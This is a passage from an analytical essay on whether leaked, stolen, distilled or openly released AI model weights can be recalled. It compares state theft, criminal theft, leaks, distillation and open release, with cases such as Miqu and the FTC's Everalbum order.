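| Willingness to give it up | Only in exchange for something | Unlikely | Only under pressure | Some users, but not all |
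| Prospect of recall | Poor, but worth negotiating | Almost none | Fair for the model, poor for the data | Almost none |

A model stolen by a state most resembles the last smallpox stocks. The victim may know which government has it, and that government has its own reasons to keep the file from spreading. The thief could agree to delete the model in return for access to a better one or for limits on the victim's research, but the victim could never verify the deletion, because a terabyte fits on a portable drive that the thief could hide from inspectors. An agreement could more realistically require the thief to stop running the model in large data centres, which inspectors can visit. That would remove most of the military and research value of the theft, but someone could still steal the hidden copy later.

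Recall is less likely to work if criminals have stolen the model. There may still be only a few copies, but the police don't know where they are, and the thieves might sell or publish them. The police have a chance of recovering the copies only if they find the group before that happens. Arresting the members might cause a release if someone outside the group has instructions to publish the file.

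Leaked weights are easiest to recall before anyone posts them online. Until then, the developer often has a list of everyone with authorised access, as Meta and Mistral did, and could ask them to return or delete their copies. This chance may disappear within hours, since Miqu was on 4chan the same day its uploader posted it on Hugging Face. After that, takedown requests like Meta's remove little more than the easily accessible copies. The developer can still respond much as Microsoft did in 2017, by finding out what attackers could do with the leaked material and repairing as much as it can.

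A distilled model is in several ways easier to recall than a publicly leaked one. The American developers have named the companies they suspect, and a distilled model that its owner sells only as an online service may exist in just a few data centres. Governments can also put pressure on a company with customers and property. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete face recognition models that it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. An American company that distilled a model by fraud could face a similar order. But the Chinese companies accused of distillation are mostly beyond the reach of American courts, and Beijing rejects the accusations.

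Deleting a student model also doesn't delete the answers that trained it. A company that has saved them can train another model and truthfully say it no longer has the first. Investigators would have to find billions of words of ordinary-looking text, which the company may have mixed with its own data or sold to others. A deletion order would mainly delay the company and make it pay for another training run. If the company has already published the student's weights, deleting the company's own copies achieves almost nothing.

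Open release immediately fails nearly every condition for a successful recall. The developer has invited everyone to make copies, and many holders are businesses that depend on the model. Re-creating the model is expensive for a small actor, but other developers may publish one of similar ability within months. A recall would therefore have to cover a group of models from several countries, including some whose developers see nothing wrong with them.

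A data centre with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy Kimi K3's files in about 21 minutes, and other companies were already selling access to K3 on the day of its release. Even if a developer withdrew a very large model before many people had finished downloading it, some companies would probably already have copies.
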